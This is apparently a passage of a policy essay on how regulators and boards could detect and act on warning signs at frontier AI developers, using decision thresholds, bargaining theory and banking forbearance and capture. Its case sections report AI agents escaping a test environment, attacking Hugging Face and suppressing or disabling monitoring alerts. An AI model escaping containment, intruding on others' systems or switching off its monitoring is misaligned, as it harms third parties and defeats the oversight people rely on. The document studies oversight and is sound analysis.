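# Early Warning Signs of a Dangerous AI Developer: Whether Regulators and Boards See Them and Act in Time

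## Early warning signs, and the bodies that could act on them

An early warning sign of a dangerous AI developer is something people observe while the company is still easy to restrain, and that raises the probability of serious harm later. An overseer is any body with authority to restrain the company, such as a regulator, an attorney general, a legislature's agency or the company's own board. Bank supervisors and securities regulators have worked with such signs for decades. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, the record is short, and much of it consists of allegations that no court has tested. In both finance and AI, the main questions are whether overseers systematically give the signs too little weight, why they would, and when earlier action does more good than harm.

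In 1980, the British historian of science David Collingridge gave the standard account of the dilemma of control. In a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he observed that early in a technology's life, when people could still control it, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes much of the later difficulty to people and firms that have come to depend on the technology and resist changes to it. California has such an interest in AI. Budget projections credit investment in the industry with helping to turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*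 (2026). The state's attorney general still sued OpenAI, so this kind of dependence makes action harder but does not determine what an overseer will do.

The UCLA article adds a second argument to Collingridge's, taken from work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch a fish stock can sustain, and political pressure pushes officials to resolve the doubt in favour of a larger one. These officials have some evidence, unlike Collingridge's overseers, but they read it too optimistically. That is much closer to what people mean when they say an overseer ignored a warning.

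Neither argument makes control hopeless. Collingridge drew mainly on the record of nuclear power, pollution and the automobile up to the 1970s. Since then, the UCLA article argues, industrial democracies have cut pollution and run civil aviation and most of their nuclear plants with very few deaths. Nuclear plants were few, technically competent organisations ran them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Control has been less successful for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which fairly describes general-purpose AI. But very few companies work at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States, so an overseer could identify the companies to monitor even if it did not know exactly which signs to look for.

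Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge favoured decisions that people can correct when they turn out to be wrong, and that he wanted society to keep several technical options open. He did not recommend waiting for better knowledge. His approach gives an overseer more options, such as demanding documents, ordering a test or delaying a release. Each of these does less harm than closing a company if the warning sign proves misleading.

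### Five kinds of sign

Collingridge wrote about technologies, but these warning signs concern organisations. Ball and Ramakrishnan give reasons to watch the organisation. Legislators have often tried to identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, which is a poor proxy. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Some risks also lie outside any single model, such as how well a company watches for sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan address whom the law should cover, but not which facts about a company predict harm. The possible warning signs fall into five kinds.

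Several of the examples come from one lawsuit. In July 2026 AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*,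 2026).

Escalating conduct is a series of acts, each going somewhat further than the last. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, and that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days in July. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is the company's own count, and nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

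Rapid growth is the most ambiguous warning sign, since a harmless company with a good product also grows fast. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, and links half of it to rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Growth on that scale may outpace a company's own controls, and it shortens the time in which an overseer can easily restrain the company.

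Evasion of oversight covers concealment, obstruction and misleading answers. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites CyberScoop's reporting. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. A company that expects a lawsuit has ordinary legal reasons to say little, so a thin reply is weaker evidence of evasion than a false one.

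Departures and complaints by insiders are valuable because staff see what outsiders cannot, though insiders may have grievances or see only their own part of the company. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). When other states sued over ChatGPT in October 2026, OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

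The last kind of warning sign covers incidents, where something has gone wrong, and dangerous capabilities, where a test has found that a model could do serious damage. The attack on Hugging Face is both. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", so the dispute in California is about what the company should have seen and done beforehand.

### From a sign to a decision

A warning sign has an effect only if someone records it and it reaches a person with authority who believes it and acts. Each step can fail on its own. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape before the attack, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A company that missed the signs needs better monitoring, but one that ignored them needs different people or incentives.

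Incidents involving AI agents are hard to record. A former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, writing in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), points out that OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The number of recorded incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches for them, so a developer that never searches can have a cleaner record than one that does. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

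Warning signs can also fail to reach an overseer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

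Belief is the hardest step for outsiders to observe. The Oman Observer column argues that the summer's incidents are easy to dismiss because none of them did consequential harm. Action is easier to observe, though it comes in degrees. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said that the Commission planned formal proceedings, while a spokesperson said that it had so far sent only requests for information. Those requests are a response, but whether they are sufficient depends on what the Commission knew and what else it could have done.

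### Who can act, and how

A developer's board has the broadest powers and can use them without proof that anyone has broken a law. It can dismiss the chief executive, refuse to fund a training run or hold back a release.

State attorneys general can sue under laws that predate AI, though they still have to persuade a judge. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts, without waiting for federal rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). In the California case, Attorney General Bonta wants an order that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he alleges, along with penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation, IBTimes UK reports. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for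 a company of OpenAI's size. Courts may count violations differently, but the order matters more than the penalties.

Consumer and competition agencies can compel documents and bring cases over deception or abuse of market power. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission handles both consumer protection and competition. Competition law addresses safety only indirectly. For example, Bloomberg's *Google Hit by EU Abuse of Dominance Probe Over AI Tools* (2025) reported that the European Commission was investigating whether Google had imposed unfair terms on content creators and favoured its own AI model over rivals.

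The EU AI Office has powers designed for acting on warning signs. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Officials can also question a company's staff and order changes, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for employees to report suspected violations (JURIST, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

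Some American states have passed AI laws that assign roles to particular authorities. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, receives reports of critical safety incidents from frontier developers. Public testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examine models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, but they work by agreement with the developer and cannot forbid a release. The bodies that learn of a danger therefore tend not to be the ones with the power to act on it. A developer's board could have both the knowledge and the power, but it is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

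### How to test for underweighting

An overseer underweights a sign when it responds less strongly than the sign's evidential value and the consequences of error justify, given what it knew at the time. The error can be a false alarm, which is an intervention against an actor that would not have caused the harm, or a miss, which is a failure to intervene against one that goes on to cause it. Even an overseer that weighs every sign correctly will miss some dangerous companies, because acting on every faint sign would do more harm than it prevented, so a single miss is weak evidence of underweighting.

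Testing whether overseers give a sign the right weight requires a dated record of the sign, the overseer's response, the harm that a false alarm and a miss would each cause, and the later history of every company that gave the sign, including those that proved harmless. Researchers can then check how often harm followed when the overseer left a company alone. The overseer underweighted the sign if that rate was above the threshold at which intervening would do more good than harm, and overweighted it if it acted against companies whose risk was below that threshold. The misjudgment is systematic only if the errors lean the same way across many cases.

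An overseer may fail to act for reasons other than misjudgement. The warning sign may never have reached it, though that is no excuse if it chose not to look. It may also have lacked the power to respond, so a fair test compares its response with what it could lawfully have done. Before August 2026, the Commission could get access to models only if developers agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered access, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to any. The AI Act's reach is still disputed. It largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and according to Hardwareluxx, specialists doubt that it covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official, however, holds that it can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market.

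The usual argument that institutions underweight warnings relies on a list of disasters, which can't show how often they do so. The Oman Observer column identifies warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger disaster, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown, and infers that institutions repeatedly discount evidence. The warnings were real, but the cases were selected because they ended in disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers object in writing before 50 of 100 rocket launches, and that one of those 50 fails. Investigators find the objection on file, and readers conclude that managers ignored a clear warning. No inquiry covers the other 49 objections, which preceded safe flights. Postponing all 50 launches might still have been right if losing a crew is terrible enough and a delay does little enough harm, but judging that requires knowing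 how often launches fail and how much harm each outcome does, and a list of disasters provides neither. The list also omits every occasion on which someone heeded a warning and nothing happened.

OpenAI's reply to California is, in effect, about the missing cases. If agents have escaped from tests at every major developer, an escape at OpenAI is weak evidence that OpenAI is more dangerous than its rivals, though it may still be a warning sign about all of them.

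Experiments on hindsight have found that knowing the outcome also changes how a sign looks. The June incident involving the Australian websites looks like a rehearsal to a reader who knows about Hugging Face in July, but someone who came across it in June could not have made that comparison. The column acknowledges that after a disaster "what was once ambiguous suddenly looks unmistakable".

No kind of evidence is both free of these problems and about AI developers. Researchers can use theory to work out how strong a sign must be to justify action, but only observation can show whether overseers fall short of that standard. Experimenters can isolate a cause of misjudgement by showing different sequences of signs to randomly chosen groups, though their subjects seldom have a supervisor's training or a career at stake. Supervisory records, such as bank examiners' ratings, cover both sound and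 failing firms, so researchers can count false alarms and misses, but overseers understand banking far better than AI. Natural experiments, in which a new rule or an accident of timing makes some overseers act earlier than others, come closest to measuring the effect of early intervention, though only for that rule and industry. A post-mortem can show at which step a warning stopped, but not how often such warnings are wrong. Case reports on AI developers are the only direct evidence, and they are few, recent and largely the claims of litigants.

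## Theory: how strong a sign must be before acting on it is justified

How much weight an overseer should give a warning sign depends on how bad a false alarm and a miss would each be. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the products, wages and investment that people lose when the overseer intervenes against a harmless developer. Let L be the loss from a miss, meaning the harm that an intervention would have prevented. If p is the probability that the developer is dangerous, intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and leaving the company alone has an expected cost of pL. Intervening is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

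p > C / (C + L).

L includes only the harm that the intervention would prevent. If an order to delay a release would avert half of the damage, L is that half. The formula also omits the cost of intervening against a dangerous developer, which the overseer can subtract from L.

Economists use the same rule to decide when a forecast of a financial crisis justifies action. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2017) takes it from the decision theory of Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage. Under its formula, a government that acts whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds 20% treats a missed crisis as four times as bad as a false alarm. *The threshold model revisited* derives the medical version step by step as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same expression as C/(C + L) with top and bottom divided by C. Doctors mostly apply the rule by intuition.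 *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that they may treat malaria on a fairly weak suspicion because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a lung lesion.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to C, while p depends on the evidence. Two officials can therefore agree on how likely a developer is to be dangerous but disagree on whether to act.

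### A worked example

These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers. Suppose 2 of every 100 developers are dangerous (the base rate), and a sign, such as a false answer to a regulator, appears in 80% of dangerous developers and 10% of harmless ones. The sign is eight times as common among dangerous developers, so its likelihood ratio is 8.

Among 1,000 such developers, 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones show the sign. Seeing the sign therefore raises p, the probability that a developer is dangerous, from 2% to about 14% (16 in 114). About six out of seven developers that show the sign are still harmless.

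If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm (L = 3C), the threshold is 25%. An overseer who can only close the company or leave it alone should then leave it alone, because closing all 114 would prevent 48C of harm but cause 98C. If L = 20C, the threshold is just under 5% and the overseer should act, because closing all 114 would prevent 320C of harm and still cause 98C. Closing becomes the better choice when L exceeds about 6C.

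The value of p also changes with the base rate. If 1 developer in 100 is dangerous, one sign gives a p of 7.5%; if 5 in 100 are, it gives 30%. Economists have argued about this sensitivity. Sarlin proposed in 2013 that early-warning models should include the base rate. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected that the results then shift with small changes in officials' assumed preferences. Sarlin and von Schweinitz later showed that the two methods give the same threshold once one converts the weights. A formula that leaves out the base rate therefore still depends on it through the choice of weights, where the dependence is harder to see.

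A dispute over the threshold arose in British merger control. In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority used the balance of probabilities to decide whether a merger would do harm. This sets the threshold at 50% and treats blocking a good merger and allowing a harmful one as equally bad. RBB's *A question of balance* (2019), a consultancy's comment, reports that a panel under the economist Jason Furman proposed a "balance of harms" test instead. Truth on the Market's *The Furman Report is a Flimsy Basis* (2020), a blog post, objected that harmful mergers are rare. It cited an estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that 5.3% of drug-industry acquisitions are "killers", in which the buyer shuts down a potential rival's product, and argued that an authority could hardly stop more of these without also blocking good mergers. That is probably true, but with a base rate of 5.3% and no other evidence,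 blocking a merger is still worthwhile if a killer acquisition does more than about 18 times as much harm as blocking a good merger.

An overseer has to state its own estimates of C and L and set its threshold from them, preferably before it has a particular company to judge. With only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, it has far too few past cases to tune a threshold to. In simulations of up to 10,000 observations, Sarlin and von Schweinitz found that thresholds fixed beforehand from the costs alone did better on new data, on average, than thresholds tuned to the old data, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

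### Adding signs together

Suppose that a second sign appears, also with a likelihood ratio of 8, and that it is independent of the first, meaning that among harmless developers, and separately among dangerous ones, a company with the first sign is as likely as one without it to show the second. The odds that the developer is dangerous start at 2 to 98. The first sign multiplies them by 8, to 16 to 98, and the second multiplies them by 8 again, to 128 to 98, a probability of about 57%. That is well above 25%, so even with L = 3C the overseer should now act.

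An overseer can miss this answer even after judging each sign correctly. One official looks at the first sign, correctly concludes that 14% is too low to justify acting, and closes the file. When the second sign arrives, another official starts again from 2%, also gets 14%, and closes the file. The estimate would still be 14% after ten signs handled this way. Out of 1,000 developers, about 23 show both signs, and about 13 of those are dangerous. Leaving all 23 alone would lead to about 38C in expected harm, while acting against all of them would lead to about 10C in false alarms. The officials would have avoided the loss by keeping the first sign on file and starting from 14% when the second arrived.

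The opposite mistake is to multiply the likelihood ratios of signs that share a cause as if the signs were independent. Fast growth can lead to both late safety reports and a wave of resignations at a harmless company. Suppose that, for this reason, half of the harmless developers with the first sign also show the second, compared with 80% of the dangerous ones. The second sign has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, so p rises to 21% instead of 57%, and 21% is too low to justify action when L = 3C.

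In the extreme case, two signs are reports of the same event. The attack on Hugging Face appears in California's complaint, OpenAI's own reports and many press articles, but it is one incident. Sarlin and von Schweinitz note that early-warning models with uncorrelated variables are practically non-existent. An overseer should therefore expect signs to overlap, and should ask how often a harmless company that already had the earlier signs would also show the new one.

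### What waiting buys and what it costs

So far the overseer has compared acting now with never acting, but it could also wait for more evidence and decide later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar choice about whether to develop wild land when the development can't be undone. Leaving the land alone for now has extra value to someone who expects to learn more about what it is worth, even if that person is not averse to risk. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, and the OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) made a related argument about companies' investments, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the two ideas fit together.

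Whether this argument favours holding back depends on which choice is irreversible, though people sometimes take it as a general case for regulators to do so. A developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, which favours stopping the release. Closing a company is also hard to reverse, because its staff leave and its customers go elsewhere, and that favours leaving it open. Delaying one release for three months avoids both of these hard-to-reverse steps.

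The worked example can show how much delay is worth. Suppose that L = 20C, the overseer has seen one sign, and a one-year procedure will reveal whether the second sign is present. The developer doubles in size every four months, so it will be eight times larger when the procedure ends. If the cost of closing it by mistake grows in proportion, a false alarm will then cost 8C. L stays the same because it is the harm the developer would eventually do.

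| What the overseer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 2.81C |
| Intervenes now | 0.86C |
| Waits a year, then intervenes if the second sign appears; a false alarm still costs C | 0.65C |
| Waits a year, then intervenes if the second sign appears; a false alarm now costs 8C | 1.25C |

If the developer did not grow, waiting would be the best choice, even though one sign is already enough to justify action. Growth makes acting at once better. Waiting would also be worse than acting at once if the cost of a false alarm stayed at C but more than about a tenth of the harm became impossible to prevent during the year. With L = 3C, an overseer that waits for the second sign reaches a probability of 57%, but by then the threshold has risen from 25% to 73%, so not acting would be right both at the beginning and at the end.

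Climate economists have found much the same trade-off. The textbook account in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) is that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a high risk of a sudden tipping point favour early action.

The argument for waiting also assumes that time brings information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that in Arrow and Fisher's case the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. With AI, some of it arrives only when a developer builds or deploys a larger model, so a complete halt would cut off some of the information the overseer is waiting for. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that safety research uses the same computing power that developers use to make more capable models, and that nobody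 knows in advance how productive the research will be. A month's pause is therefore worth more if the developer spends it on safety research, but even then it is worth little if the research leads nowhere.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both ways of learning together. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it cares more than society does about the gains or less about the harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may scale in each period and adjusting the cap as it learns. Society does not lose if the company goes slower than the cap, because even a company biased towards growth has seen a reason for caution. Among policies that achieve this result, the cap is the only one the regulator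 would still want to carry out later, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

This is a good argument for slowing a developer down before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled and can impose a penalty large enough to deter any company from exceeding the cap, which is not true of an overseer that learns about incidents from the press.

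### Why a growing developer's promises may not be enough

A developer under suspicion could offer a bargain, in which the overseer leaves it alone now and it agrees to accept restraint later, once its models become more powerful. Political scientists have studied why states reject bargains of this kind. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war destroys things, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. He then considers a rising state A and a declining state B. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will be p₂, which is higher, from the next period on. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would concede without fighting, and no court can hold it to an earlier promise. The most A can do is to give B everything in the present period. B still prefers to attack now when

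δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where c is B's cost of fighting and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that each state gives to the next period compared with the present one. In words, B attacks if its coming decline is large compared with what war would cost it.

Neither state in this model is greedy or mistaken about the other. B does not expect A to attack it later, but it fears the terms it will have to accept when A is stronger. Similarly, an overseer need not think that a developer's managers are lying when they promise restraint. The managers may mean it, but in two years they may have more customers, lawyers and political support, and much less reason to give anything up.

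*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over and both are patient, one side's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points in a single period for bargaining to break down. Smaller, continuous changes need not lead to war. For an overseer, a period is roughly the time between one opportunity to act and the next. A developer that doubles every four months grows eightfold between annual decisions but only by about 19% between monthly ones, so quicker procedures could make a bargain possible where slow ones would not.

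The comparison with war has limits. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) objects that economic shifts large and fast enough to provoke a preventive war are extremely rare. This objection is weaker for AI developers, because a single company can grow much faster than a country. Fearon doubts that preventive motives alone caused the First World War, though he thinks fear of Russia's growing strength made Germany more willing to risk war.

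A more important difference is that companies, unlike states, are subject to courts. Fearon's problem goes away if a third party can enforce the agreement, and a licence condition or court order can bind a developer in a way that no treaty could bind Russia in 1914. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest where the law cannot make a company keep its promises, for instance because the company could move abroad or get the law changed. A rising state can also reassure its rival by giving up some of its new strength, and a developer might similarly give an outside body the power to stop its training runs.

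The threat of early intervention also changes how developers behave. Fearon argues that before the war of 1904 Japan could not convince Russia of its strength without revealing how it planned to win, so it kept quiet. A developer that expects intervention as soon as it reports a dangerous capability has a similar reason to keep quiet. If dangerous developers in the worked example learn to hide the sign, so that only 20% of them show it instead of 80%, its likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2. A developer that shows the sign then has a p of only about 4%, which is below the threshold even when L = 20C.

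A developer might also race to get past the period when the overseer can still easily stop it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops a superintelligent system. Neither Fearon's model nor the post shows how often companies would react by hiding or racing. An overseer can weaken the motives to hide and to race by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

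### The objection from harmless developers

The obvious objection is that this reasoning justifies acting against companies that have done nothing wrong. In Fearon's model, B attacks a state that would prefer peace. In the worked example, once L is more than 49 times C, the threshold falls below the base rate of 2%, and the overseer should close all 100 developers without seeing any sign, though 98 are harmless. Anyone who can persuade an overseer that the possible harm is large enough can justify nearly any action. Officials may also misjudge C for personal reasons, such as fear of blame for a visible mistake.

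Overseers seldom have to choose between closing a company and doing nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a third option for doctors, testing, and so has two thresholds instead of one. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats the patient at once above the upper one. Suppose an overseer with L = 3C can order a quick investigation that does a tenth as much harm as a false alarm and is as informative as the second sign. It should then leave a developer alone when p is below 8%, investigate between 8% and about 53%, and intervene without further inquiry above that. At 14%, it should investigate, whereas under the simple rule it would wait.

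Milder restrictions work in the same way. If delaying a release does a tenth as much damage to a harmless developer as closure would, and prevents half of the harm from a dangerous one, the threshold falls from 25% to about 6%, and one sign is enough. The overseer will still delay many harmless companies, but each mistake will do much less damage. This only holds if the measure does little damage and can be reversed. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A small developer could permanently lose its place in the market because of a three-month delay, in which case C is much larger than one would expect from the length of the delay.

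## Theory: why institutions hold back after a warning

An overseer can work out the right threshold for acting and still not use it, because mistakes affect the officials who decide differently from the public. In the worked example, one sign raised the probability that a developer is dangerous to 14%. If a miss harms the public 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is about 5% and the overseer should act. But suppose the official in charge would feel the full harm of a false alarm and only a quarter of the harm of a miss. To that official, a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm, which raises the threshold to 17%. Since 14% is below that, leaving the developer alone looks like the better choice.

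Several theories of why institutions hold back after a warning concern what officials stand to lose by acting. In other theories, officials are willing to act but misread the evidence or never see all of it together. Better monitoring would help those officials, but it would do little to move an official who already knows about the danger and prefers to wait.

### Forbearance

Forbearance is an overseer's decision to delay or soften action against an actor it knows is in trouble or in breach. Pike and Thomson (1992), in *FDICIA's Prompt Corrective Action Provisions*, recall that before the 1980s most economists assumed US regulators would close insolvent banks promptly. The economist Edward Kane was the first to challenge that assumption.

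In *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, Kane (1989) starts with a savings bank that takes new kinds of risk. The fund insuring its deposits is slow to notice, and by the time officials see the problem, the hidden losses may be large compared with the fund. Closing the bank would make the losses public and raise the question of why nobody had acted sooner, so officials wait. An official who waits may have moved to a better job, with a clean record, before the bank fails. Meanwhile, the owners of an insolvent bank have an incentive to gamble, because they keep any winnings and the insurer covers the losses.

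Kane draws on legislative hearings and sworn depositions about a case in Ohio. In 1980, state examiners found that Home State Savings Bank was lending too much to a securities firm, E.S.M., and recommended strong and immediate action while the losses were still small. Instead, successive heads of the state's savings and loan division negotiated non-binding agreements and repeatedly approved new branches. Home State lost $145 million through E.S.M., and a run by its depositors forced it to close in March 1985.

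If Kane is right, officials become more lenient as a firm's trouble gets worse, because they have more to hide. Officials who had only misread the evidence would become stricter as it mounted. His theory also suggests that a new official, who can blame a predecessor, should act quickly. The Ohio case does not fit this prediction well, since each new head of the division left the problem for the next.

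Boot and Thakor (1993) showed that an official who does not plan to leave can still have a motive to delay. Their model, as summarised in *The Economics of Bank Regulation* (Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor, 1995), has two periods. In the first, a bank chooses how much risk to take, and the regulator can check the choice and ask for a safer one. In the second, the regulator sets the level of capital below which the bank must close. It would be best for society to close the bank once its capital is so low that its owners would prefer a gamble that loses money on average. But the regulator also wants a reputation for checking banks well, and a closure suggests that its earlier check failed. It therefore closes banks too late, which leads banks to take more risk in the first period. The model implies that an overseer will be most lenient towards firms it has already approved. An institute that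 had tested an AI model and found it safe would have more to lose from raising an alarm later than one that had never examined it.

Forbearance is sometimes justified, however, because closing a bank cuts off its borrowers and some troubled banks find new capital. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite one model in which forbearance is sometimes the best policy and another in which it never is. In *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (Kahn and Santos, 2015), regulators forbear during crises because closures harm society. Each delay can then be the right decision at the time, even though banks that expect delay will take more risk. Regulators would need to commit to a policy in advance, since better judgement at the time would not solve this problem.

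The evidence on the cost of delay is also incomplete. Pike and Thomson cite an estimate that delay added $66 billion, in 1990 dollars, to the cost of resolving savings and loans that closed between 1980 and 1990 or were expected to close later. Because the estimate is based on failures, it leaves out any institution that received the same leniency and recovered.

Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take set measures against a bank when its capital falls below set levels. Using data from March 1992 and the levels then under discussion, Pike and Thomson calculate that the rule would have required action against 291 commercial banks. The federal deposit insurer already had 981 institutions on its list of problem banks, more than three times as many.

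Overseers who hold back may also have lacked the means to act. In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, Kane (1987) blames Congress as well as the savings and loan insurer, because Congress would not give the insurer the staff or money to deal with the insolvencies. *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, concludes that forbearance is less of a concern when there is a credible procedure for an orderly bank closure. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for a frontier AI developer, so it is more important that overseers have milder measures available.

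### Capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler published a more cynical theory in 1971. In his theory, consumers are numerous and poorly informed, while producers are few and have a lot at stake. Producers can therefore organise more easily to lobby, finance campaigns and offer officials future jobs (ProMarket, 2021). Officials favour the side that can reward them, so the industry gets the regulation it wants. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

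In Stigler's theory, industries want rules that keep competitors out, so a captured regulator should be lenient with established firms and strict with newcomers. An official who is only hiding an old mistake has no reason to treat the two differently. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) reports that Microsoft was among those that proposed AI licensing in 2023. A large company might support licences because smaller rivals could not afford them or because it believes the technology is dangerous, and its support alone does not show which.

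In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss argue that people often diagnose capture on weak evidence. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that as the commission aged, it would increasingly see things as the railroads did. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it is only a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the matter.

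Carpenter and Moss accept that capture is real, but their definition requires proof that a regulator abandoned the public interest at the industry's urging. Philip Wallach, reviewing their book, calls this standard exceptionally demanding, and Carpenter and Moss concede that probably no case meets it without controversy. In the book's conclusion, they distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no regulation. They suspect strong capture is far less common.

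Research on officials who move into industry has mixed results. Badev and colleagues report that banks became less risky after hiring a top executive with regulatory experience. They also report that some supervisors may have become too familiar with the banks they supervised. An AI regulator that recruits from developers would gain people who understand the technology, but some of them might hope to return to those developers.

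### Dependence on the company

Even without lobbying, an overseer can also hold back because it needs the company to succeed. The company may provide tax revenue, jobs, software that a hospital or an army relies on, or an advantage over a rival country. As the company grows, so do these benefits, and the overseer has more to lose by restraining it. In banking, this led to the doctrine that some banks are too big to fail.

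Overseers are right to count these benefits in C, the cost of a false alarm. They go wrong if they count all of C but only part of L, the harm from a miss. This error is likely when the benefits are local and the harm falls elsewhere. Overseers in the company's home state or country will then probably be more lenient than equally well-informed overseers elsewhere. A captured regulator, by contrast, would favour the company even if the public got nothing from it.

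California is a partial test of this theory. Its attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, and sued in November, even though budget projections attributed the state's return to surplus partly to AI investment. But he is elected separately from the governor and does not write the budget, so the theory applies more directly to the governor and the legislature. Dependence can also make an overseer stricter, because a state that relies on one industry would lose a lot if a disaster ruined that industry.

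### Split files and the burden of proof

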